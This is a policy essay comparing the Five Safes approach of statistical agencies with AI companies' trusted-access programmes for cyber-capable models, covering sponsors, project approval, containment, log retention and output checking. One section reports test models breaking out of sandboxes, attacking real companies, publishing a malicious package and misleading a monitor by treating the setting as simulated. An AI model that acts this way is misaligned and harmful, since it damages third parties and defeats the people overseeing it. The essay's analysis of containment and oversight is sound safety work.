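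The bug hunter may be able to get round this by registering a company, finding another flaw and arranging for the public catalogue to credit it to the company. Anthropic accepts a recent credit in a testing firm's own name as one form of proof, and it lists no minimum number of staff for firms that have one. Anthropic might still turn her down. If it accepted her, she would be her own sponsor and supervisor, attesting that her company had checked her background and would control the devices she used. This would show that she was willing to fill in the forms, but it wouldn't make her any safer as a user.

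The requirement has some value because firms with several staff offer more than paperwork. But if Anthropic wants a second person to watch the work, it could ask for one directly. A freelancer who could name a qualified colleague to review her logs would meet that aim better than a company with one employee.

### Sponsors who are not employers

Another organisation could perhaps sponsor her, such as a bug bounty platform, which runs reward programmes for many companies. A platform that has worked with her for years knows which of her reports were accurate and whether any company has complained about her. This is better evidence than a letter confirming that she has a job.

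A platform might also be able to supervise her. Each company that offers rewards publishes a list of the systems that hackers may test, so the platform has a record of what the owners have authorised. It could give her access only through its own workspace and block any target that isn't on a list. It may be better placed to do this than many employers. It would still need staff who could tell whether a long run by a team of agents was going wrong, and they would be expensive.

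Bearing the consequences of misconduct is the hardest part of sponsorship. If a platform lost all its access because one hunter broke the rules, thousands of honest hunters would lose access over something they couldn't have prevented, and few platforms would accept the risk. A quota would work better. The platform could sponsor twenty people at first and lose places when one of them broke the rules, which would give it a reason to choose carefully. American consortia already divide access by quota, though they do it to share costs.

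Eurostat's test helps to separate serious sponsors from organisations that only grant membership. A bug-bounty platform could suspend a hunter or remove her from its private programmes, so it would have real leverage over someone who earned her living there. An online forum could do little more than delete her account.

Anthropic's rules currently leave little room for independent testers. If an organisation relies on outside testers, the testers' own firm should apply. A platform that let independent hunters prompt the model would probably count as a kind of product Anthropic doesn't yet accept. A testing firm might be able to add a freelancer to its named team, since the published rules don't explicitly limit the team to employees. The firm would have to give her a company account and a device it controlled, and run a background check. She would then be working much like an employee, which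 might suit her for a three-month contract but not if she values choosing her own targets.

The American centres can sponsor people they don't employ because the Census Bureau does most of the supervising. A bug bounty platform that only confirmed a hunter's record would not be supervising her, so either the platform or Anthropic would have to pay someone to read her logs.

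## Safe projects: approving the purpose

Someone reviewing a bug hunter's logs can spot misuse only if they know what the bug hunter is supposed to be doing. Statistical agencies establish a project's purpose before the researcher gets access to any data. In the UK, even an accredited researcher needs separate approval for each project and may use the data only for that project.

### What a researcher has to show

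Under the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Project Accreditation Application Guidance* (2021), an applicant states her question or hypothesis. She should describe her method in enough detail for an experienced researcher to see what kind of statistical model she will build and how she will deal with bias. She names every dataset and explains why published figures would not be enough. If she wants to bring in data from elsewhere, she needs evidence that its owner agrees.

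The research must be lawful and go through an ethical review. A university committee can do the review, or the researcher can complete the UK Statistics Authority's self-assessment form. The public body that holds the data must also agree to the project and can always refuse, according to the Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*.

The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Project Accreditation Example Application* (2022) describes a study of why people from ethnic minorities faced a higher risk of dying from COVID-19. The researchers planned to use census and hospital records linked to deaths to test whether deprivation, household size or chronic illness explained the difference. They hoped the answer would help the government target vaccination. According to notes beside the example, unrelated questions belong in a separate application, and a later request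 for more data may need another review. The approval therefore covers only this study, not other research on ethnic inequality.

Approved projects go on a public register. The UK Statistics Authority accredited project 2025/084 on 16 April 2025. For this project, two researchers from the Institute for Government, a think tank, are studying how pay differences between the public and private sectors affect the recruitment and retention of public sector workers. They get access under the Digital Economy Act 2017. The entry lists four datasets: a survey of hours and earnings, a version of it linked to tax records, and two versions of the Labour Force Survey. If either researcher asked for hospital records, it would be obvious that the request did not fit the project.

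### Judging the public good

By law, serving the public good includes informing people about social and economic matters and helping to develop and evaluate public policy. The application form turns this into seven purposes, and a project must serve at least one:

- providing evidence for public policy decisions
- providing evidence for the delivery of public services
- providing evidence for decisions likely to bring significant benefits to the UK's economy, society or quality of life
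- replicating, validating or challenging official statistics
- replicating, validating or challenging existing research
- significantly extending understanding of social or economic trends
- improving the quality, coverage or presentation of existing statistics

The applicant explains who will benefit and how the results will reach them. She normally has to publish, because the UK Statistics Authority is unlikely to accept that secret findings serve the public, though it makes rare exceptions for work such as national defence policy. The Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026) adds tests of analytical merit, feasibility and privacy, but the panel sees only the applications that need its advice.

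*Defining the Public Good in Applications to Access Public Data* (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2021) examined what applicants write. All 12 sampled panel applications promised evidence for policy decisions, but only one offered to check or challenge official statistics. The regulator suggests that researchers may be reluctant to criticise the figures in case it counts against them. The sample is small, and applicants don't have to claim all seven purposes. Still, such caution would be understandable, because one of the original aims of "safe projects" was to avoid embarrassing ONS.

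The test also depends on the applicant's own forecast of how the study will be used. Reviewers can judge whether a study could inform policy, but not whether a minister will read it.

Ritchie and Tava, who put safe projects before the other four safes, point out that refusing to share data may leave the data holder no worse off while depriving everyone else of useful research. An AI company is in a similar position when it turns away a hospital's security team. The refusal removes one risk to the company, but someone else can still find the flaws in the hospital's systems.

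Sometimes a researcher can't write a sensible hypothesis until she has seen the data. She may not know whether enough people answered the question she cares about. She can apply for exploratory access, which lasts up to 12 months and lets her study the data's strengths and limits. She can't publish anything or take any results out, so she needs approval for a full project if she finds something worth pursuing.

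### Three kinds of approval in security work

A security tester who says that her work is approved might mean any of the following:

- The owner of a system has given her permission to test it.
- An AI company has approved her type of work, such as penetration testing.
- Someone has approved one task, such as a two-week test of a particular bank's website.

Approval for penetration testing doesn't give a tester the right to attack a bank that hasn't hired her, and a bank's permission doesn't oblige an AI company to give her a model.

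British researchers need both the data owner's agreement and approval of the particular project. The AI companies mainly approve types of work and rely on users to get the owner's permission.

| Scheme | Owner's permission | Type of work | Single task |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK research data | Data owner agrees to each project | Must serve a listed public purpose | Approved project by project |
| Anthropic | In-house and government red teams confirm that each test has advance permission | Set by tier; separate approval for each customer service or product | No general requirement |
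| OpenAI | Users must own or operate the system, or have explicit permission | Set by tier; separate partner programme for customer products | No general requirement |
| Google | Threat simulation must be authorised | Listed dual-use tasks, for defence and academic research | No published requirement |

Every applicant to Anthropic describes what her team does and how it will use Claude. For Red Team Access, an in-house or government team also confirms that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. This is a promise about future tests, and Anthropic's published rules don't require the team to send in each authorisation.

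Commercial testing firms' preparation list doesn't include that confirmation, although they too are allowed to do only authorised work. The redacted statement of work that a small firm may submit proves that a client once hired it, but not that the next target has agreed.

Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access more closely, together with the US government. Even so, applicants show that they have authority to test a type of system, such as power grids, and don't have to submit every test for approval.

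OpenAI's participant terms restrict customers to "Approved Use Cases", which cover any legitimate, defensive and authorised security purpose rather than specific projects. The application still has some force, because a customer breaches the contract if it doesn't report a material change to what it told OpenAI. Government users have a narrower permission. They may use this access only to support an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure that the government has validated, and not for general corporate security.

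None of the three companies' published rules includes a public-good test like the British one. A firm can get access to protect its own payroll system even if nobody outside the firm benefits. That seems reasonable, because keeping intruders out is a good enough purpose, and a firm shouldn't have to publish a paper about it.

### Internal and external use

By default, Anthropic's customers may use the programme only for internal work, which mostly means testing their own code, products and infrastructure. Internal work also includes independent bug bounty research and independent coordinated disclosure. So a bug hunter who tests someone else's website under a bounty scheme is doing internal work, while a firm that the website's owner hires to test it is doing external work.

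A testing firm with Red Team Access needs a second approval before it can use Claude for clients. It has to explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. Anthropic approves the service as a whole, not each engagement. This lets Anthropic check that the firm isn't passing the model on to unvetted people, but it doesn't show whose systems the firm will test next.

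OpenAI also limits ordinary Daybreak approval to internal use and directs companies with customer-facing work to its partner programme. On the *Become a Daybreak partner* form, these companies describe the customer's need, the proposed use and the capabilities they hope to provide. The rules are less clear about a tester whose client never uses the model. OpenAI forbids extending Daybreak to customers but allows tests of other people's systems with explicit permission.

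### A penetration test with a written scope

Suppose an online shop hires a firm to test its security for two weeks. The contract lists the website and the customer database, forbids anything that might crash them, and gives a number to ring if something goes wrong. Such a contract is already close to a project application. Its research question is whether an outsider can reach customers' card details, the listed systems take the place of datasets, and the shop's signature gives the owner's permission. The firm would fail the British publication rule, since publishing the flaws before the shop fixed them would help thieves.

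An AI company could approve this test as a single task. It would need to check that the client was real and controlled the listed systems, and it could then block the model from attacking anything else. But the shop may rent its server from a hosting company, which might also have to agree.

The test might also uncover a password on the website that opens a supplier's system, which the shop has no authority to let anyone enter. A careful tester would stop and ask, much as an economist would apply for another dataset. An AI agent working overnight has to do the same, so someone must be available to answer it. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* reports that OpenAI recommends defined authorisation scopes and human oversight for riskier activity.

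### A search through open-source code

A researcher who wants to look for flaws in widely used open-source software has a harder time filling in the form. She can name the software, such as cURL, which programs use to transfer data over networks, but she can't name the flaw before she searches. She can honestly hypothesize only that the software probably has a flaw somewhere.

Requiring the owner's permission doesn't restrict her much either, because she can attack her own copy on her own computer without asking anyone. But any flaw she finds will also be in other people's copies, so almost everyone at risk is someone who hasn't agreed to the work. In the shop's case, by contrast, the owner who gives permission also bears much of the risk.

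The software's maintainers can at least agree to take part. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reports that more than 30 open-source projects, including cURL, Go and Python, have joined Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with the security firm Trail of Bits. The maintainers can then be ready to fix the flaws that researchers find, though they can't consent on behalf of all their users.

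Exploratory access lets a researcher look around without a hypothesis, but she can't take her results out, so she couldn't tell maintainers about the flaws they need to fix. A better model would let her report flaws only to the maintainers, and would require further approval before she turned one into a full exploit. Anthropic's tiers divide the work in roughly this way, although the line is awkward when a working exploit is the best way to confirm a flaw.

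British rules on publication may also move a little closer to security practice, where some delay is normal. ONS's *Digital Economy Act 2017*, a consultation that closed in October 2026, proposes criteria that would let researchers delay results or leave out details in exceptional circumstances. The Authority would put the reason on a public register.

### Malware from an infected hospital

In the third case, a hospital's computers stop working and an investigator finds an unfamiliar program on one of them. She wants a model to analyse it and explain what it does. The program might lock files until the hospital pays, or it might have been copying passwords for months. If she had applied for approval before the incident, she could have said only that she would analyse whatever programs she found.

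The hospital can let her examine its computers, and nobody needs permission from the criminal who wrote the malware. But the criminals may control the malware through a server they have hijacked from a dentist's surgery. If she breaks into that server to look around, she is attacking the dentist's system without permission, and she could not have listed that server at the start.

Approval by type of work handles this case better than approval of each task. Anthropic and OpenAI allow malware analysis even in their lowest tiers, and Google DeepMind lists it among the dual-use tasks that Fairwind members may carry out. But the category's boundaries are unclear. OpenAI's overview puts malware analysis under both defensive operations and offensive testing. An investigator might have a good reason to ask a model to repair a damaged sample so that she can watch it run, but she would still be asking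 for working malware.

### Approving a programme of work

Standing approval, which covers a programme of work for a fixed period, is one way round these problems. The open-source researcher might get permission to look for memory errors in thirty named projects for a year, testing only her own copies and reporting only to the maintainers. She wouldn't have to predict what she would find, but she would have to apply again before testing a live system.

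Some British projects already look fairly broad. Four government researchers registered Project 2025/040 in 2025 under the title "Business growth and productivity analysis and research". That title could cover many papers, although the application may have been more specific. The project lists five business datasets, which still limit its scope.

In the current AI programmes, standing approval largely amounts to approving the person. If a company lets a red team do "authorised security testing" for a year, it has mostly decided that it trusts the team. A description of the work adds something only if it rules out some uses. If the approval covered thirty open-source projects, someone reading the logs could tell that a scan of a hospital's network was outside it. If the approval said only "authorised security testing", they would have to ask the hospital whether it had agreed to the scan.

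Access regimes also need a way to hold users to the project description. A British researcher who lies about her purpose still gets only the datasets her project lists, but a tester who falsely claims to be studying open-source code can use the same model against a hospital, unless the company or her employer has blocked other targets.

The objection is harder to answer for the malware investigator, because "whatever turns up" rules out almost nothing. A company that approves her has to trust her and her employer. It can still require her to work on an isolated machine from which she, the model and the malware cannot reach the dentist's server.

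## Safe settings: where the work is done

A researcher at a secure research data centre promises not to take the records away, and the computer is also set up to prevent her from doing so. The malware investigator's isolated machine likewise adds a technical safeguard to the user's good intentions.

### Inside a secure research data centre

The UK Data Service, which runs a remote centre called SecureLab, describes a safe setting as one that prevents unauthorised use. This takes several controls besides keeping the files on the centre's own computers. An economist can open the files for her project and analyse them with the software provided. She has no internet connection there, so she can't email a table to herself, and she can't paste a figure into a document on her laptop. If she needs another program or file, staff check it and bring it in for her.

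The system logs each researcher's sessions so staff can review what she did. At a physical centre, she works in an approved room. Remote users connect over an encrypted link, and some data owners allow this only from an approved office, because nobody can see whether a researcher at home is photographing her screen.

Almost all of these controls are meant to stop information getting out. The centre has little reason to worry that the researcher's analysis will damage anything outside, because a badly written regression can at worst crash her own session.

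### Accrediting the facility

In the UK, an organisation that wants to prepare or host data under the Digital Economy Act needs its own accreditation. The UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017 Processor Accreditation Guidance* (2024) describes a security assessment, based on the ISO/IEC 27000 standards, and a capability assessment of whether staff have the skills and procedures to run the service.

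The applicant submits evidence for each control. Assessors can then inspect the building and its computer systems, interview staff and review records to see whether the controls work. A panel with an independent chair decides the application, and successful organisations go on a public register.

An ISO certificate helps an applicant but doesn't exempt it from the security assessment, because the certificate may cover a different part of the organisation. Anthropic could apply the same rule to the certificates it accepts from red teams.

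Accreditation lasts up to five years, with a security review every year. Assessors grade capability on a five-step scale from "minimal" to "mature", and an organisation needs at least the middle grade, "capable". The better its grade, the less often they review its capability. If a review finds serious weaknesses, the panel can suspend the research or withdraw the accreditation. An organisation that significantly changes its systems may also have to repeat part of the accreditation process. For an AI facility, a new model should probably count as such a change.

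One inspection can serve many data owners. An owner who wants more reassurance can read the assessment report and, in rare cases, ask to see the underlying evidence. AI companies could share inspections in the same way, so that a testing firm wouldn't have to prove separately to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that its laboratory is well run.

### Sending the code to the records

OpenSAFELY is a platform for research on the family-doctor records of more than 58 million people in England. Much as with the US Census Bureau's artificial dataset, researchers test their programs on dummy data about invented patients, and the platform then runs them on the real records. According to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY*, the programs can use only a fixed set of variables, and the real records stay on the servers of the companies that already hold them for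 doctors. Researchers connect to a remote desktop and see only the combined results, which two people check before release.

OpenSAFELY has four levels of access. Only developers at the companies that supply the electronic health record systems can see the raw records. A few OpenSAFELY engineers can see a version with the direct identifiers removed, and a similarly small group can see the extracts prepared for each study. Researchers have access to the fourth level, which contains the results.

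OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of all the code run on patient data, and makes the code public within a year. If a researcher wrote a program to single out her neighbour, the evidence would be public. The drawback is that researchers can't browse the records for something unexpected, and they have to be good programmers.

The closest AI counterpart is Anthropic's scanning product, which gives customers a list of flaws but doesn't let them prompt the model. A penetration test would be hard to run this way. The tester can rehearse on a practice network, but on the real one each step depends on how the target responded to the last, so she can't submit a finished program in advance. A public log would also have to wait until the owner had fixed the flaws.

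### The parts a provider doesn't hold

Hosted access to a model resembles a secure centre in some ways. The model stays on the provider's servers, so the customer can't copy it and the provider can log every request.

The customer's code, targets and tools usually sit outside the provider's systems. When a tester gives an agent a task, her software sends the request to the provider, and the model replies with a command. Her machine runs it and sends back the result, which the model uses to choose the next command. This may happen thousands of times in a night. The provider sees the commands and the results, but it doesn't control the machine or the network. If the tester's machine can reach a hospital's network, the agent may be able to reach it too.

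Containment therefore has to protect the model and the client's secrets from outsiders, much as data centres already protect their data. It also has to stop the model from reaching other people's systems, a risk that hardly arises in a data centre.

OpenAI advises Daybreak users to run security work in controlled environments without access to the open internet or sensitive live systems. They should also test the boundaries of these environments regularly and use permission settings that enforce the agreed scope. OpenAI "strongly" encourages customers to use a mode in its coding tool, Codex, that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they run. This advice is sensible, but a research data centre requires economists to work offline. Anthropic makes limits on outgoing connections a condition of its upper tiers, though it relies on organisations to attest to them.

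### Keeping the prompts

A provider can use its logs to investigate misuse only while it keeps them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that prompts and responses from its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, are kept for at least 30 days. Anthropic then deletes them unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each request separately isn't enough, because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. For example, a criminal might use one account to study a program, another to test a suspected flaw and a third to write the exploit, and each request could look like ordinary security work. Stored data also help reveal a stolen account, since a thief may behave differently from the owner.

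The Cyber Verification Program requires data retention and, by default, human review of the requests that automated systems flag. Human review matters because a red team's legitimate work looks like an attack, and a person may be better than an automated system at telling them apart.

A statistical agency can log its researchers' work fairly easily, since the log describes records the agency already holds. Logging a penetration tester's prompts is harder, because they may contain her client's source code, passwords and unpatched flaws, which she may have promised to keep confidential. Anthropic found that many companies, especially in regulated industries, struggled to use models with data retention. Some have rules about who may see legal advice or drug-safety reports. Others would have to tell all their customers that another company was storing data. A collection of prompts from hundreds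 of red teams would also be a valuable target for attackers.

Anthropic plans to replace its temporary exemptions, known as zero data retention, with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September. Customers will be able to keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems will look for patterns across a rolling window of activity and send any warnings to the customer, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the prompts. In November Anthropic still said it would introduce the safeguards in phases, with the exemptions remaining in the meantime.

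OpenAI is developing a similar system called Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed it in August, when OpenAI was testing it with early customers. The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who stores the prompts | What automated checks cover | Who can review flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for the Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Patterns across sessions | Anthropic's reviewers |
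| Zero data retention | Not the provider | Individual requests | Customer, from its own records |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (planned) | Customer, if it chooses | Patterns across sessions | Customer's staff |
| Private Safety Processing (preview) | Customer, or OpenAI using keys the customer controls | Patterns across sessions | Customer's staff; OpenAI learns only the category and severity |

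Sending warnings to the customer works well when a thief has taken over an account, because the customer wants to catch him, but badly when the customer is misusing the model. A firm secretly attacking a competitor would receive the warnings about its own attack. OpenAI's version is somewhat better because OpenAI gets a signal it can act on, but without the content it may not be able to tell an attack from an authorised test.

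Zero retention also weakens protection more in a trusted-access programme than elsewhere. Ordinary customers who are exempt from retention are still subject to the full set of real-time cyber filters. Approved security teams have looser filters, so fewer safeguards against misuse remain when nobody can review their prompts afterwards.

The rules can have awkward results on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which businesses use models from several companies. In October Anthropic explained that Bedrock didn't yet support human review of flagged requests. Anthropic therefore offered the Cyber Verification Program there only to customers with a retention exemption. This excluded security firms without an exemption, even if they were happy for Anthropic to read their prompts.

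### When test models reached real systems

Several organisations learned in 2026 that their test environments were less secure than they had thought. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the systems of outside companies during cybersecurity tests. The UK's AISI also found agents acting against real people and organisations.

| Tests of | How the model reached the internet | What happened |
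|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | Exploited a previously unknown flaw | Broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models | An outside partner's configuration error | Four incidents involving real third-party systems |
| Meta's model | Configuration error | Broke into another company |
| Google's models | An outside tester's apparent configuration error | Entered three companies' systems |
| Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, by AISI | AISI had deliberately allowed access | Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |

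Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors. The Google incident happened in May, when the security lab Irregular was testing Gemini models. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the models took no information from the systems they entered.

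AISI's case is different because it had opened the internet connection deliberately. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI wanted agents to be able to download tools and the tests to show what the models could really do. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though in several cases a person's vigilance prevented it.

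The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour, but nobody had been monitoring the agents as they worked. AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. Culnane and colleagues warned about this failure when they complained that the Five Safes doesn't require an agency to reassess its risks.

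In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls such misconfigurations "unacceptable" and asks for US federal testing standards and containment requirements. British data centres already have something similar in their accreditation scheme.

### How far to trust the setting

In September Anthropic published an assessment of its four incidents. The models had been wrongly told they had no internet access, and their instructions didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching would have had plenty of time to step in.

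In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks that explanation was too generous. The models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to cause harm to finish the task. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

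An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 also identified a company as real, but assumed it was a permitted target because the model could reach the company's system from the exercise and the company's name matched the fictional target's.

In a data centre, it is reasonable to assume that access implies permission, because a researcher can normally open only the files approved for her project. On the internet, an agent can reach many systems it has no permission to attack. A safe setting for an agent should therefore let it reach only authorised targets.

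The incidents also show why describing the setting is a poor substitute for controlling it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises testers to tell a model that it should not access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. The recommended instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open.

Monitoring can fail too. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors, when run on the Mythos 5 incident, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, would also have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, but trusted-access programmes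 loosen such filters.

Even finding the incidents took a long time. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January. Anthropic found it in August, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. If a customer's agent had done the same thing in January, the usual 30-day retention period might have ended long before anyone looked.

Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures may not predict what the models would do outside a simulation, but 30% is far too high to justify leaving the network open. Better behaviour makes failures less likely, but it may also encourage companies to give models more access, which lets each failure do more damage. According to Anthropic's *How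 we contain Claude across products*, the company routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation of its test environments would have prevented its own incidents. That is a strong argument for containment, although OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Agents that can find unknown flaws may find them in the software that confines them. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes an experimenter who tested GPT-5.6-Cyber and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) can't contain a modern agent with cyber skills.

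### A dedicated facility for the riskiest work

AI companies could require the riskiest work to take place in a secure facility, much as agencies do with their most detailed records. Anthropic has already written down many of the rules such a facility would need. After the July incidents it asked outside organisations testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices:

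- Run each test in a sealed environment that, by default, connects only to the model.
- Check the seal before every test, and have the model try to escape under close supervision.
- Make sure that the task can be solved without going outside the permitted targets.
- State the permitted targets and actions in every prompt.
- Use a live monitor that can end the test and alert a person.

A facility could build these rules into its computers and employ people to enforce them. Users would work on copies of the target systems, with approved tools already installed so that agents didn't need the internet. If an agent misinterpreted its task, any damage would be to a copy rather than a stranger's network. A thief with a tester's password couldn't use the model from another country, and a tester couldn't give a colleague access by lending her laptop. The bug hunter, who has no employer, could also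 benefit because the facility's staff could supervise her.

The secure facility wouldn't be completely sealed, because a model hosted elsewhere has to receive requests and send back replies. The AI company could remove that connection by installing the model inside the facility, but then it would have to protect the model there too. The facility also couldn't stop a tester from remembering a flaw and using it at home.

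It would also be expensive, because overnight runs would need skilled staff on duty. American universities already pay for a room and salaries to host a census data centre, where researchers mostly run statistics. A power company's test might require copies of its control equipment as well as its software, and the company might be reluctant to send either to a site where professional hackers work. Testers who live far away would have to travel or connect remotely, and remote connections would bring back some of the risks. These drawbacks are easier to justify for the few people with Specialized Access than for everyone who wants to check a suspected flaw.

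Much of the riskiest work could move into such a facility. Researchers can look for flaws in open-source software, develop exploits and study malware on isolated copies. But they can't test a live system there. Testing a copy of the online shop's website might reveal a mistake in its code, but not that somebody forgot to disable a former employee's password on the real server. A red team may also want to know whether the shop's staff would notice an intruder at night, which testing a copy can't show.

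The facility could open a connection only to the shop and have someone ready to close it. This would be much safer than giving the agent access to the whole internet. But if the agent found a way from the shop's server into a supplier's system, the facility would see only a connection to the shop. The shop would have to block that route itself or have someone watch its network during the test.

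## Safe outputs: what may leave

The online shop is paying for a report on its weaknesses, so the report has to leave the facility, however well the facility contains the test. Economists at a secure research data centre also need to take away results, usually tables and estimates for a paper, once staff have checked them.

### A table with three vets in it

Suppose a researcher studying treatment for alcohol dependence wants to publish the number of patients by occupation in two districts. The figures here are invented.

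| District | Nurses | Teachers | Vets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 24 | 31 | 3 | 58 |
| South | 19 | 27 | 14 | 60 |
| Both | 43 | 58 | 17 | 118 |

The centre in this example requires at least ten people in every cell, and only the cell for vets in the North, which has three, falls below that minimum. If the district has three vets in total, anyone who reads the table learns that all of them are patients. If it has four, a pet owner there can guess that her vet is probably a patient.

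The obvious repair is to delete the 3, which statisticians call suppression. But a reader can get it back from the total:

58 − 24 − 31 = 3

A reader could also use the vets' column, where 17 − 14 = 3. If the checker hides the number of nurses in the North as well as the number of vets, the reader can no longer get the answer from the row but can still get it from the column, so the checker has to hide both figures for nurses and both for vets. A reader can then work out that the North has 27 patients who are nurses or vets, but the number of vets among them could be anything from 0 to 17.

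Alternatively, the researcher could merge nurses and vets into one column, with 27 patients in the North and 33 in the South. This is tidier, but it works only if nobody publishes the nurses separately. If another paper reports 24 nurses in the North, a reader can subtract 24 from 27 and find the three vets again. This is called differencing, and to prevent it the checker has to know what other researchers have already published from the same records.

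Business figures can be risky even when no cell is small. For example, a district might have six builders' merchants, one of which makes nearly all the sales.

 

Suppose the centre requires a published total to cover at least five firms, and a researcher wants to publish the combined annual sales of six. The firms sell £90 million, £4 million, £2 million, £2 million, £1 million and £1 million, so the total is £100 million. If the second and third largest firms pooled their figures, they could subtract their combined £6 million from the total and estimate the largest firm's sales at £94 million, which is only about 4% too high.

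Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, describe a rule against this. With the sales in order from the largest, x₁, to the smallest, xₙ, a total passes if

x₄ + x₅ + … + xₙ ≥ (p ÷ 100) × x₁

where the centre chooses p. If p is 10, the three smallest merchants would need combined sales of at least £9 million. They have £4 million, so the total fails.

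Regression coefficients are usually much safer, because each one depends on many people. Checkers usually confirm that the data contain at least ten more observations than the model has coefficients. A model with fifty coefficients fitted to fifty people could reproduce every person's record.

### Rules and judgement

A centre can treat its minimum of ten as a fixed rule, which is easy to apply but hard to write so that it is neither too strict nor too loose. Preen and colleagues give the example of cells containing zero. A table showing that nobody in a region earns more than a certain amount reveals something about everyone who lives there, but a table showing no cancer of a particular organ among people born without that organ reveals nothing.

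Under principles-based checking, the minimum is a starting point, and a researcher can ask for an exception. She has to show that:

- the result doesn't disclose anything sensitive
- it is important
- there is a good reason to treat the request as exceptional

The checker makes the final decision. The researcher and the checker both need training, because neither can look up the answer. This approach allows useful results that a fixed rule would block, but it requires a checker who can refuse a persuasive senior researcher.

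### Software that helps the checker

Checking outputs takes skilled people, and there aren't enough of them. Preen and colleagues quote a warning from DARE UK, a British research-data programme, that the shortage is already stopping secure centres from expanding.

One answer is to replace the checker with fixed rules, as DataSHIELD does. This set of programs for analysing sensitive data gives researchers a restricted list of commands and never shows them the records. Some of its rules are looser than standard practice. For example, it allows researchers to see the highest and lowest values in a group, each of which may belong to a single person.

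ACRO, a free software package, does some of the routine checking but doesn't replace the human checker. It is part of a toolkit called SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs). A researcher puts "acro" in front of her usual command for a table or regression. The software produces the result, tests it and marks it as pass, fail or review. She can then suppress or round the risky figures, or explain why the centre should make an exception. The checker sees the result, the tests and the researcher's explanation on one screen, and the software records the decision.

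ACRO could warn the researcher about the three vets in the table of patients before she wrote a chapter that relied on them. But a pass means only that the result has met the minimum checks. ACRO tests each result as the researcher produces it, so it doesn't catch differencing between tables. Statistics Netherlands has tools that can be worth using where differencing is a serious problem, but users have to describe each table to the software first. That suits an agency that publishes the same tables every year better than a researcher who keeps changing hers.

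OpenSAFELY and four Scottish data centres gave feedback on SACRO and tested whether they could install and run its code. Public Health Scotland and SAIL, a Welsh health databank, are among the organisations now deploying it. Their interest suggests that the software meets a need, but doesn't show how many unsafe tables it catches or how many hours it saves.

### What a security team would submit

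A checker in a security facility would see very different outputs. The table shows four common ones.

| Output | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw report | Locating and repairing the mistake | Knowing where to aim an exploit |
| Working exploit | Proving the flaw and testing the repair | Breaking into unrepaired systems |
| Patch | Repairing the software | Comparing old and new code to find the flaw |
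| Detection rule | Recognising an attack | Changing the attack so that the rule misses it |

The detection rule is probably the easiest output to release, because it helps defenders much more than attackers. The exploit is the hardest, because disabling it removes the evidence that the vulnerability can be exploited, whereas a researcher can merge two columns of a table and still publish a useful result.

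Testers can make a demonstration less harmful, for instance by having the exploit open the calculator on the target computer instead of copying files. This prevents accidents, but someone who steals the exploit can replace the calculator command with their own. A tester who asked for an exception under principles-based checking could easily show that her exploit was important, but not that it was harmless.

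Claude Mythos Preview built an exploit of this kind for wolfSSL, a cryptography library that, according to Techzine, billions of devices use. An attacker could use the exploit to forge the certificates that browsers rely on to recognise a genuine website, then run a convincing copy of a bank's site. Anthropic announced the flaw after the maintainers had patched it, but held back the full technical analysis for later.

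That delay has limited value, because a patch can reveal the flaw it repairs. If a programmer fixes the V8 flaw by putting back the missing check, anyone who compares the two versions can see where it was missing, which puts everyone who hasn't installed the patch at greater risk. The programmer can't blur the changed lines as an agency blurs ages, because the software needs those exact lines.

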